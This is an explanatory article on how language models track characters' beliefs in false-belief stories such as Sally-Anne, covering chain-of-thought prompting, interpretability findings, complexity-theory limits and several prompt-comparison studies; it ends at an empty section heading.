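# Chain-of-thought prompting and belief tracking in language models: what step-by-step reasoning improves and where it falls short

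## Belief tracking and step-by-step prompting explained

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to reason from them. In an everyday example from *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024), a friend remarks that it is a bit hot while you stand next to a closed window, and you work out that she would like you to open it. Belief tracking, a narrower skill within theory of mind, means keeping an up-to-date account of what each person in a story or interaction believes as things happen that some of them see and others miss.

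This problem arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, in any text about people who know different things. Since 2022, researchers have known that these models often solve multi-step problems better when prompted to write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The early successes were mostly in arithmetic, and it is not obvious that they carry over to tracking beliefs.

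The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them lets one predict behaviour. They showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a human actor facing a problem, such as shivering beside a broken heater, and then offered it photographs, one of which showed the solution (a lit wick, in the case of the heater). The chimpanzee consistently chose correctly. Its choices suggest that it understood the actor's purposes, but they aren't evidence that it tracked the actor's beliefs, because it could choose correctly without separating the actor's view of the facts from its own.

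In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the original false-belief task, in which participants must work out what someone believes when that belief no longer matches the facts. Children aged three to nine watched a protagonist put an object in one place, then saw it move to another while he was away. They had to point to where he would look when he came back. According to the abstract, reprinted on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the sketches they watched, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, because the four- to six-year-olds had lost track of the original place in only about 20% of the cases where they answered incorrectly.

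In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987), Perner, Leekam and Wimmer found that younger three-year-olds still failed false-belief tasks when they remembered the essential facts, and when the experimenters took care to prevent them from misunderstanding the question. The researchers concluded that these children could not assign conflicting truth values to one proposition, such as treating "it is in the cupboard" as false in fact but true for the protagonist.

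### The Sally-Anne story, event by event

The best-known version of the false-belief test dates from 1985 and has two characters, Sally and Anne, in a room with a basket and a box. A full record of the story would be a table with one column for the actual state of the world and one for each character's beliefs.

| Event | Where the marble is | Where Sally believes it is | Where Anne believes it is |
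|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sally puts her marble in the basket; Anne watches | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| 2. Sally leaves the room | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| 3. Anne moves the marble to the box | Box | Basket | Box |
| 4. Sally comes back | Box | Basket | Box |

The third event is the most important because it creates an information asymmetry, meaning that some participants have seen or heard things that others have not. The world column and Anne's column change, while Sally's has to stay the same.

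"Where is the marble?" is a reality question, and the answer is the box. "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is a first-order question, and the answer is the basket. "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" is a second-order question. The order of a belief is its depth of nesting. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the number of mental-state attributions a question requires. The table has no column for the second-order question, so we have to add one. Anne saw Sally leave, so the new column records that Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

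The second-order question therefore has the same answer as the first-order one. This is a weakness of the plain story, because a model could ignore the words "does Anne think" and still answer correctly. If Sally instead peeks through the window during the third event and Anne does not notice, the two answers differ. Sally will look in the box, but Anne still expects her to look in the basket, so only a model that tracks what Anne thinks Sally believes gets both right.

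A language model answering these questions has access to the whole story, including the sentence about Anne and the box. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how the attention mechanism, the core of current models, blends information from earlier passages into the representation of each later word. Nothing in that design hides the third event when the question is about Sally. To answer correctly, the model has to ignore that event when working out Sally's belief but still use it for the reality question a line later.

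### Two classic designs and their controls

Psychologists call the Sally-Anne design *unexpected transfer*. The other classic design is *unexpected contents*. In a typical case described by Sobel (2023) in *Growing out of your own mind*, a child sees a crayon box, opens it and finds birthday candles. The experimenter then asks what an absent person would think is in the box, or what the child thought was in it before opening it. Sobel pooled the published studies and found that three-year-olds did better on the question about their own earlier belief, while older children did better on the one about the other person's.

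When researchers give language models the unexpected contents task, they usually describe a character who sees the container. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) mentions a bag labelled "chocolate" that has popcorn inside. The label misleads the character, who is wrong from the start, whereas Sally's belief in the unexpected transfer task was true until the object was moved. Unexpected transfer is closer to belief tracking because it has a sequence of events to follow, and researchers can make that sequence longer.

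A correct answer to a false-belief question is weak evidence of belief tracking without a control. In a true-belief version of the Sally-Anne story, Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble to the box, so the right answer becomes "the box". A model that always names the marble's first location would pass the false-belief version but fail this one. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses true-belief tasks as a baseline for another reason. A model that fails them may not have understood the story, so its errors on false-belief tasks aren't specific evidence about its theory of mind.

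Research with children shows that subtler shortcuts exist. Fabricius and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, ran false-belief tasks with three locations instead of two. A boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue box, his mother moves it to a green one, and a red box goes unused. According to Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs*, young children chose the blue and red boxes half the time each. They seem to have reasoned that Maxi did not see the move and so must choose the wrong box, without working out what he believes. With two boxes, that rule yields a perfect score because there is only one wrong box to choose.

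Researchers also disagree about what passing a belief-tracking test would mean, and no experimental control will settle that. Hu and colleagues separate two claims that researchers tend to conflate: that a model gives the same answers as people, and that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They draw a comparison with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching its own head. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but we would learn nothing about self-recognition. Most studies of belief tracking likewise measure only a model's answers.

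### Asking a model for its steps

The simplest way to test a model on the Sally and Anne story is to give it the story and the question, with no solved examples. This is called zero-shot prompting. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples first, and the model follows their pattern without further training.

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model, by instruction or worked examples, to write intermediate steps before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few sentences of working between the question and answer in each example they gave the model. In one example, a coin starts heads up, Maybelle flips it, and Shalonda does not. The working is that the coin was flipped once, which is an odd number of times, so it is now tails up. With eight worked examples, the largest models more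 than doubled their scores on a set of maths word problems. The gains appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more, and on one-step problems scores barely improved or fell. When the working came after the answer, the models did about as well as with no working.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced an instruction-only form in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step", then used a second prompt to feed the model its own working and request the final answer. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, an OpenAI model of the time scored 17.7% zero-shot and 33.8% with eight ordinary examples. It scored 78.7% with the added sentence alone and 93.0% with eight worked examples. So most of the benefit came from the working rather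 than from seeing examples.

Two of the other tests Kojima and colleagues ran are closer to belief tracking. When the model had to follow three objects through a series of swaps, adding the sentence raised accuracy from 31.3%, about what guessing would give, to 52.4%. On four-step coin problems, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 91.4%, but 12.8% is suspiciously low for a yes-or-no question. With a different wording of the answer prompt, it rose from 53.8% to 87.8%, which is probably the fairer comparison. The sentence did not help on commonsense questions, and on one set accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Belief stories require the model to follow a changing state, as with the swapped objects, and also, as with the commonsense questions, to know things the story leaves out, such as that a person outside the room cannot see into the basket.

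Some invented answers to the Sally-Anne story show the difference. A direct answer is "In the basket." A reasoned answer might be: "Sally put the marble in the basket. She left before Anne moved it, so she did not see the move. She still believes it is in the basket and will look there." But a model could also write: "Sally put the marble in the basket. Anne moved it to the box. The marble is now in the box, so Sally will look in the box." Everything in that answer is true except the final clause, which relies on where the marble is instead of where Sally believes it is. This error can't occur in the coin problem, which involves one state of affairs and no points of view. Early trials of such prompts on belief stories accordingly gave mixed results, and Hu and colleagues conclude that structured prompting does not solve every problem.

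Since late 2024, the instruction to reason step by step has often been unnecessary because developers have trained reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score), to produce long reasoning before they answer. The text of this reasoning is called a reasoning trace. OpenAI presented an early reasoning model, o1 (now deprecated), in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The model solved 74% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong high-school students, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

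The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each training question, the first version of the model produced 16 attempts. A simple program scored each one for a correct final answer and for the required layout, with the reasoning marked off from the answer. Each attempt's score *r* then became an advantage,

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

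and training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Nobody gave this version examples of good reasoning, yet its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), with checks and changes of approach along the way. The questions came from mathematics, coding and logic, where a program can verify the answer. Whatever such training does for belief tracking, it does by carry-over.

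Reasoning models also complicate the comparison. Researchers can test a step-by-step instruction by running the same model with and without it. But a reasoning model differs from an ordinary one in both its training and how much it writes, so it is hard to know which caused a difference in results.

### What makes belief tracking harder

The four-event story is no longer much of a challenge for language models. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4, then a leading model, solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Later models routinely pass the standard versions. Researchers now focus on harder stories, and a story can become harder in several ways that are easy to confuse.

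Belief tracking gets harder as people are added, because each newcomer needs a column in the table and the solver has to check who was in the room at every event. Deeper nesting also makes it harder. Answering "Where does Ben think Anne thinks Sally will look?" requires a record of who saw whom see what, even if Ben is already in the story and no events are added. Psychologists have asked children aged five to ten second-order questions, as in *John thinks that Mary thinks that…*, and some tests for language models now go to the fourth order. Hu and colleagues cite work in which accuracy dropped as the order rose. Adding events makes the task harder too. A solver may have to keep track of Sally's belief about the basket through two hundred further events, most of them irrelevant, and if it misses one early departure, it may get everything after it wrong.

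Tests seldom vary these factors one at a time. Chen and colleagues describe a general move from short narratives to multi-turn conversations, and a conversation that several people join and leave adds both participants and events. In nearly all the tests they survey, the model only reads about the participants and never interacts with them.

Testing the same model on the same stories with and without written reasoning can show whether reasoning helps with more people, deeper nesting or more elapsed events. A low score on a hard conversation cannot show this by itself, and many studies of groups and long interactions never ran the condition without reasoning.

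## Theory: what written steps add, and how the task grows

A model that answers "In the basket" straight away has to compute the answer inside its network. Current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and add something to every list at each layer. Some of what a layer adds comes from attention, in which one position compares a "query" with "keys" at earlier positions and copies information from where they match. Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, and all its computation before the first word of output has to fit into them.

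### How a model finds a belief without writing anything

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this work on simple stories with two characters. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is told that characters only have beliefs about what they did or saw, and is asked, for example, what Bob believes the bottle contains. It has to reply at once with a drink or "unknown". The instruction-trained version of Llama-3-70B got 95% of these questions right when neither character could see the other, and 92% when the story stated who could see whom. The 8-billion-parameter version got 35% and 9%. The study did not test written reasoning.

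The researchers found a recurring pattern that they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference to an item. One copy, the address, sits beside information that may be useful later. The other, the pointer, moves to the place where the model needs that information. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and brings the information there, as a call number on a catalogue card leads a reader to the book with the same number on its spine.

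For the question about Bob's bottle, the steps are as follows:

1. The model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink.
2. It copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", which binds the three together.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of their IDs reach the last token of the prompt and act as pointers. They retrieve the ID of the matching drink, so the model now has "first drink" but not yet "beer".
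4. A second lookback uses that ID to retrieve the word "beer".

The evidence comes from interchange interventions, in which the researchers ran the model on two stories, copied some of its internal numbers from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as their account predicted. In one test, the correct answer was "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the second. Copying the second story's numbers at the last token after layer 56 into the original run changed the answer to "tea", so by then the model had already retrieved the drink. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which was the correct answer to neither story. The copied numbers held a pointer to the first drink, which was beer in the original story. This is strong evidence for the account, because "beer" would be hard to explain if the model had simply carried the answer word forward.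 Each experiment used 80 cases, and similar tests placed the binding of character, object and drink at around layers 33 to 38.

The model uses a third lookback to track visibility. When the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model forms a visibility ID at that sentence, and later tokens use it to retrieve information about Carla. The model's answer about what Bob believes is in the cup then changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Copying the visibility sentence's activations from a story where Bob could see Carla produced this change at layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the question and answer tokens produced it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the change occurred only when both sets were copied, as expected if an address and a pointer have to match. It is less clear what this lookback retrieves. It may be Carla's ordering ID, but that can't be determined from stories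 with two characters.

These interventions used only questions that the model answered correctly, so they explain its successes better than its failures. Also, characters in these stories who miss an event have no belief about it, rather than a false belief like Sally's. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied false beliefs directly, with texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Three models with about 7 billion parameters had one set of internal numbers that holds a colour and another, at the question, that selects whether the model reads out Anna's belief or the reality. Swapping the first set between texts changed answers about reality as strongly as answers about belief. Swapping the second switched the model between belief and reality without bringing in a colour from the other text. This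 suggests that a model could store Sally's belief correctly and still answer "the box" because it reads out the stored real location instead.

### Where a single pass runs out

The lookbacks happen in sequence. The model can't retrieve the drink until it has the drink's ID, and it can't get the ID until it has bound the drink to Bob. Each stage uses some of the model's layers, and the model has the same number of layers however long the story is. If every update in a story depends on the previous one, a long enough story will need more stages than the model has layers, unless there is a shortcut.

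Complexity theory makes this more exact. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that networks of logic gates can solve when the depth of the network stays fixed and the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Researchers believe that this class leaves out the general problem of simulating a finite-state machine. Such a machine reads its input one symbol at a time and updates its state by a fixed rule,

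*q*ᵢ = δ(*q*ᵢ₋₁, σᵢ),

where *q*ᵢ is the state after symbol σᵢ. The table for the Sally-Anne story has this form. With a fixed set of people, places and orders of belief, each row is a state and each event is a symbol.

But some machines, including the one for the Sally-Anne story, have shortcuts. Sally believes the object is where it was last moved while she was in the room, so a model can search for that move instead of working through the events in order. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, report that even a simplified transformer, in which each attention head picks a single position, can apply any rule about the order of symbols that first-order logic can express. The rule for finding the last move Sally saw is of this kind.

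Shuffling is different because nobody knows a fixed-depth shortcut for tracking it. If Anne keeps swapping the contents of five cups while Sally watches only some of the swaps, Sally's belief depends on every swap she saw, in order. So the limit on answering in a single pass depends on the kind of events in the story as well as their number. A long story in which people only come and go and move a marble may be difficult for a trained model in practice, but these theorems do not show that it needs written steps.

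### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that written steps can overcome the limit. Their first theorem is that for every regular language (a set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise), some transformer can read a string of *n* symbols, write *n* + 1 intermediate steps and then correctly decide whether the string belongs to the language.

The proof constructs a transformer that reads the input and then writes the machine's starting state. At each later step, the transformer uses attention to fetch the next input symbol, applies the update rule to that symbol and the last state it wrote, and writes the new state. The text therefore serves as a memory that the network lacks, and each step needs at most a few layers. In the Sally-Anne story, this would mean writing out the table one row at a time.

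A second theorem extends this to Turing machines, the standard model of a general computer. Write CoT(*t*(*n*)) for the set of problems that some transformer can solve with *t*(*n*) written steps on an input of length *n*. Then

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*).

The set on the left contains the problems a Turing machine can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps, and the set on the right contains those it can solve with about *t*(*n*) + log *n* cells of memory. If the number of written steps can grow as any polynomial in *n*, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically in *n*, transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, according to the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect.

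The positive results come with conditions:

- The model's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the total length of the text.
- Each attention head divides its attention equally among the positions that match best.
- The model can pick out part of its internal numbers before it normalises them, a slight generalisation of the usual design.
- For the Turing machine result, each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself.

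The claim that written steps add power also depends on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose hardest problems include simulating finite-state machines. Most complexity theorists believe the conjecture, but nobody has yet proved even that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

Experiments on abstract tasks also support this. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) compared transformers with and without written steps on problems such as composing permutations, which is equivalent to tracking shuffled cups. Accuracy was much higher with written steps, especially in models with few layers. More layers can also help. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) gives a task that transformers of fixed depth can't solve without written steps, but can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's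 length.

None of this guarantees that a trained model will write the right steps. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their construction shows what a transformer could express, not that training would find it. In a belief story, the construction also assumes that the model has the update rule. The model from the first section that wrote "The marble is now in the box, so Sally will look in the box" had plenty of room to write out steps, but it updated the wrong column.

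### How many beliefs there are

Writing out the full table becomes laborious once nested beliefs have columns too. Suppose there are *n* people and one fact, such as where the marble is. A belief of order *k* about that fact is a chain of *k* names, such as "Ann thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks". If people always know their own beliefs, "Ann thinks Ann thinks" adds nothing to "Ann thinks", so we can leave out chains in which the same name comes twice in a row. There are *n* choices for the first name and *n* − 1 for each later one, so the number of chains is

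*n*(*n* − 1)ᵏ⁻¹.

"Ann thinks Ben thinks Ann thinks" still counts, because Ben can be wrong about Ann.

| People | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Orders 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 45 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 80 | 320 | 425 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 7,290 | 8,200 |

With five people there are 320 chains at order four and 425 altogether. This overstates the work in two ways. A single question asks about one chain, so a model that reads the question first can ignore the other 424. (How accurately models answer fourth-order questions is a matter for "Longer reasoning: models trained to think before answering".)

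Many chains must also have the same answer. Suppose everyone in a room sees whatever happens there, including who else is present, and people who are away assume that nothing has changed. Then a chain's answer is the object's location after the last move that everyone named in the chain saw together. This depends only on which people the chain includes, so the 425 chains can have at most 30 different answers. The rule can fail when someone sees something in secret, as Sally does when she peeks through the window unnoticed.

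### Worst cases in the logic of belief

Dynamic epistemic logic, a formal theory of how knowledge and belief change, shows how much harder belief tracking can become when events are more secretive. It represents uncertainty with possible worlds, so Ann believes something if it holds in every world she considers possible. It represents an event as a set of things that might be happening, some of which a person may be unable to tell apart. In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, de Haan and van de Pol (2018) give an example in which Ayla flips a coin and hides the result from Blair. Blair knows that Ayla has seen the result, but doesn't know whether it was heads or tails.

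Updating the model means pairing each old world with every version of the event that could happen in it. One hidden coin flip can therefore double the number of worlds, and 20 such flips can turn one world into more than a million.

Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, proved that checking whether a statement holds after such events is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input, and its hardest problems probably need far more than polynomial time. In a paper on theory of mind specifically, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, modelled an observer who is given a starting situation and a sequence of actions and has to judge a statement about someone's beliefs. That is PSPACE-complete as well.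 Restrictions make a large difference:

| What the problem allows | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed situation with no events | Polynomial time | Aucher and Schwarzentruber |
| Only announcements that everyone hears | Polynomial time | Aucher and Schwarzentruber |
| One person, a single specified actual world and event, and events that change no facts | Polynomial time | De Haan and van de Pol |
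| Two people and three basic facts, where one person may learn something while the other learns only that this happened | PSPACE-hard | De Haan and van de Pol |
| Any sequence of actions, with few actions and few possible events in each | Tractable | van de Pol and colleagues |

"Tractable" in the last row means that, with *u* actions and at most *e* possible events in each, the running time is at most *e*ᵘ times a polynomial in the size of the input. This is manageable when *e* and *u* are small, whatever the order of the belief. But if the other quantities can grow, the problem is NP-hard even for first-order beliefs. Van de Pol and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the common view that deep nesting is what makes theory of mind computationally intractable. They add that people may still find deep nesting difficult for other reasons, such as limited working memory.

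A transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps can solve only problems in P. If P and PSPACE differ, as nearly everyone expects, it can't solve every belief problem of this kind. The same limit applies to any ordinary computer program that runs in polynomial time. This limit concerns the hardest cases, which are much harder than a story about a marble and a few departures.

### How many events a question needs

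A more practical way to measure difficulty is to count the events that matter. Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*, do this with what they call state events. They first choose the thing that the question is about, which may be an object's location or somebody's belief about it. A state event is a point in the story where that thing changes, or where someone leaves and so stops seeing changes. The complexity of the question is

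*T*(target) + τ × (sum of *T* over everything else in the story),

where *T* is a number of state events and τ is a discount, which they set between 0.05 and 0.2. The second term is there because a model has to notice that an irrelevant event is irrelevant.

In the Sally-Anne story, the marble's location has two state events: Sally puts the marble in the basket, and Anne moves it. Sally's belief has three, because her departure counts too. If we track only these two things and set τ to 0.1, the question about Sally's belief has a complexity of 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.2, and the question about the marble has 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3.

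The researchers labelled 50 problems by hand from each of five existing tests. The table gives each test's average counts, the resulting complexity if τ is 0.1, and the best score that any model they tested reached with chain-of-thought prompting. The models are all from 2023 or 2024.

| Test | Relevant state events | Other state events | Complexity (τ = 0.1) | Best chain-of-thought score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
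| FANToM (conversations) | 2.4 | 59.4 | 8.4 | 40% |
| Adv-CSFB (altered false-belief stories) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 71% |
| ToMi (Sally-Anne-style stories) | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 63% |
| MindGames (logic puzzles about knowledge) | 1.2 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 55% |
| SocialIQa (everyday social situations) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 74% |

Huang and colleagues report a strong correlation between complexity and the models' average error rate. I would not put much weight on a correlation across five tests, and the order is imperfect, since MindGames has the second-lowest complexity but also the second-lowest score. In the clearest case, FANToM, the questions need no more relevant events than ToMi's, but those events are mixed in with about 59 others. The correlation uses only scores with written reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning helped.

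In the same study, the researchers cut each story into chunks and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to describe the situation and everyone's beliefs after each chunk. The model did best with one chunk on the two tests with about one relevant event, three on ToMi and FANToM, and four on Adv-CSFB. This fits the idea that a useful written step corresponds to a change in what the model has to track. However, most tests available at the time required tracking only one to five such changes, and the researchers did not test the measure on higher orders of belief.

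### How errors add up

Even a model that knows what to write will sometimes get a step wrong. If each update succeeds with probability *r*, independently of the others, all *m* updates succeed with probability *r*ᵐ. At 99% reliability, five updates all succeed 95% of the time, but 100 updates all succeed only about 37% of the time:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366.

So a model could do well on most existing short stories and still be unreliable on a long one, even if it handles each event equally well in both. Small improvements in the reliability of each update also matter more than they seem to. If each update is 99.9% reliable, 100 updates all succeed about 90% of the time.

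Independence is a strong assumption, because errors often share a cause, such as a single missed departure. To take an extreme case, a model that gets every update right in 99% of stories and every update wrong in the remaining 1% also has an average reliability of 99% per update, but it gets through 99% of the stories without a mistake. In the other direction, updates may become less reliable as the text grows, in which case 37% is too optimistic. (The measured decline over many turns belongs to "Long interactions and changing beliefs".)

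Some mistakes also don't affect the answer. If Sally comes back and looks in the box, what the model wrote earlier about her belief no longer matters. Similarly, a mistake about Ben may not matter for a question about Sally. The formula gives the chance of a perfect record, which can be much lower than the chance of a correct answer.

Checking can correct errors before they spread. If a check caught and corrected nine errors in ten, reliability per update would rise from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of 100 correct updates would rise to about 90%. This only works if the check doesn't repeat the model's mistakes, and a model rereading its own reasoning may well repeat them.

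Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, used a conventional program to check the actions in each story. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, first turned the story into a list of actions. The program then carried out the actions that were possible in the current state, ignored the rest, and recorded the state after each one. GPT-4o then answered the question with chain-of-thought reasoning. Compared with giving the model only the list of actions, adding the checked states raised accuracy from 77.4% to 88.3% on questions about household activities, from 79.6% to 88.8% on stories with several people, and from 74.7% to 80.0% on FANToM. This comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning itself helped.

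This kind of repair has limits. The researchers inspected 40 of the remaining errors. In 13, the record of states was wrong or incomplete. In one of these, GPT-4o had labelled a kitchen cabinet as a place instead of an object, so the program rejected events that had really happened. In the other 27, the record was correct, but the model still drew the wrong conclusion about what someone believed or wanted.

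None of this proves that chain of thought must fail at belief tracking. The theorems about transformers support using written steps, the hardness results apply to every method, and the 37% figure depends on the reliability we assumed. At 99.99% reliability per update, the same 100 updates would all succeed 99% of the time. We can reasonably expect written steps to help most when each update depends on the last, and failures to become more common as the number of updates grows. Experiments are needed to measure how reliable a trained model's updates are and whether writing them out makes them more reliable.

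## Prompt comparisons on short stories

*Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey, 2023) tested four OpenAI models on short belief stories, with and without written reasoning: Davinci-2 and Davinci-3, released in 2022, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, released in March 2023. It adapted 16 belief stories from a brain-imaging study. In one, Sarah puts her high heels under her dress and goes shopping. Her sister borrows the shoes and later leaves them under Sarah's bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes they are under her dress. Another 16 "photo" stories served as controls. They had no characters whose beliefs mattered, but many involved outdated information, such as an architect's photocopy of a floor plan made before a door was added to the original.

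One prompt contained only the story and the question. A second added "Let's think step by step". A third began with two worked examples that included the reasoning. The fourth combined these examples with the step-by-step wording. Each model answered each question 20 times, so every score on the belief stories is an average over 320 answers.

GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 79% with the plain prompt to 89% with the step-by-step wording and 100% with both the wording and worked examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from about 50% to 56% with the wording, 75% with the worked examples and 91% with both. Davinci-3 rose from about 63% to 83% with both. Davinci-2, the only one of the four that OpenAI had not trained with human feedback, did not improve.

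### What the 100% score rests on

The 320 answers cover only 16 stories, and GPT-4's errors fell almost entirely in four of them. It answered those four correctly 16% of the time, which is equivalent to missing 4 × 0.84 ≈ 3.4 of the 16 stories, or 21 percentage points, the full gap between its score of 79% and 100%. GPT-4 answered the question about Sarah's shoes correctly without any help. In one of the four stories it failed, Jill orders a latte, the cashier mishears and makes a mocha, and the question is whether Jill thinks her drink will taste like a mocha.

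GPT-3.5-Turbo's starting score was low because it often replied that the story did not contain enough information, and the researchers marked such replies wrong. Both worked examples end with a definite answer ("So, the answer is: No"), so part of the 41-point rise may come from the model learning to give one rather than from better belief tracking.

The researchers graded every reply by hand and were lenient towards some hedged answers. They accepted one reply that said Sarah's sister might have told her about the shoes, so it was unclear what Sarah assumed. They rejected another that retold the story correctly and concluded that it was unclear what Sarah assumed. A longer reply has more room to mention the right reasoning somewhere, so this leniency could favour the prompts that ask for steps. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey say that few answers were borderline and most of those came from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

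The worked examples also resemble the test. In one, Ian replaces Anne's lasagna with spaghetti after she has left. In the other, some girls are asleep when a power cut melts their ice cream. Both follow the pattern "she was absent, so she doesn't know", as does the story about Sarah's shoes.

To test whether the models were just copying that pattern, the researchers retested each model on the stories it had failed, four for GPT-4 and six for Davinci-3, using worked examples that did not involve beliefs. Accuracy still rose, which counts against simple copying, but there were only ten cases, and some of the new examples still resembled belief problems. In one, an explorer's map shows an island as it was before the sea rose, much like an outdated belief. The main experiment also didn't test solved examples without reasoning, so it can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of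 the reasoning steps.

People scored 87% on the same stories, but this is a poor basis for judging GPT-4's 100%. The 125 online participants had 18 seconds to read each story and then answered on a new screen, while the models had access to the text while answering. The researchers also say a direct comparison is not warranted.

### When the steps lead back to the real location

In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2024) used much larger sets of questions and got mixed results. They drew 1,000 questions from ToMi, the collection of Sally-Anne-style stories described above, and 800 from BigToM, which has more natural stories written with GPT-4's help. Every question had two possible answers. On ToMi's false-belief questions, an instruction to reason step by step raised GPT-4's accuracy from 25.5% to 74.25% but lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 67.25% to 34.0%.

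Guessing would give about 50%, so GPT-4's 25.5% and GPT-3.5-Turbo's 34.0% are too low to be explained by uncertainty alone. The researchers describe a typical error. A woman fills a cup with whole milk, a man swaps it for oat milk while she isn't looking, and she adds cinnamon and serves the drink. Asked which latte she believes the customer received, a model reasoning step by step often answers "oat milk and cinnamon". It has followed the events correctly but reported what was in the drink instead of what the woman believes. The invented answer in the first section, in which Sally looks in the box, contains the same error.

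Their remedy, SimToM, uses two prompts. The first has the model list the events the character knows about. The second contains only those events, followed by the question. In the latte story, the second prompt leaves out the swap, so the model answers from a version that doesn't mention oat milk. With this perspective-taking step, GPT-4 scored 87.75% on ToMi's false-belief questions and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 81.0%.

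In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) later reran three of the models on the same ToMi questions with the same plain and step-by-step prompts. The table shows the percentage of false-belief questions each model answered correctly, with the Wilf figure before the slash and the Jeon and Lee figure after it. All four models date from 2023.

| Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | Perspective-taking step |
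|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28.25 / 32.8 | 24.0 / 39.2 | 40.0 / 48.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39.25 / 39.3 | 16.5 / 31.9 | 35.5 / 50.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.25 / 64.6 | 34.0 / 55.3 | 81.0 / 81.0 |
| GPT-4 | 25.5 / not tested | 74.25 / not tested | 87.75 / not tested |

In the rerun, step-by-step reasoning still hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo, but by 9 points instead of 33. It helped Llama-2-7B, which it had hurt in the original test. OpenAI changed GPT-3.5-Turbo over time, which may explain some of the difference. But Llama-2's parameters are fixed, so its scores probably changed because of how the researchers sampled the replies or extracted answers from them. A single step-by-step score on ToMi is therefore weak evidence, even when it is based on a thousand questions.

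### Larger and more varied tests

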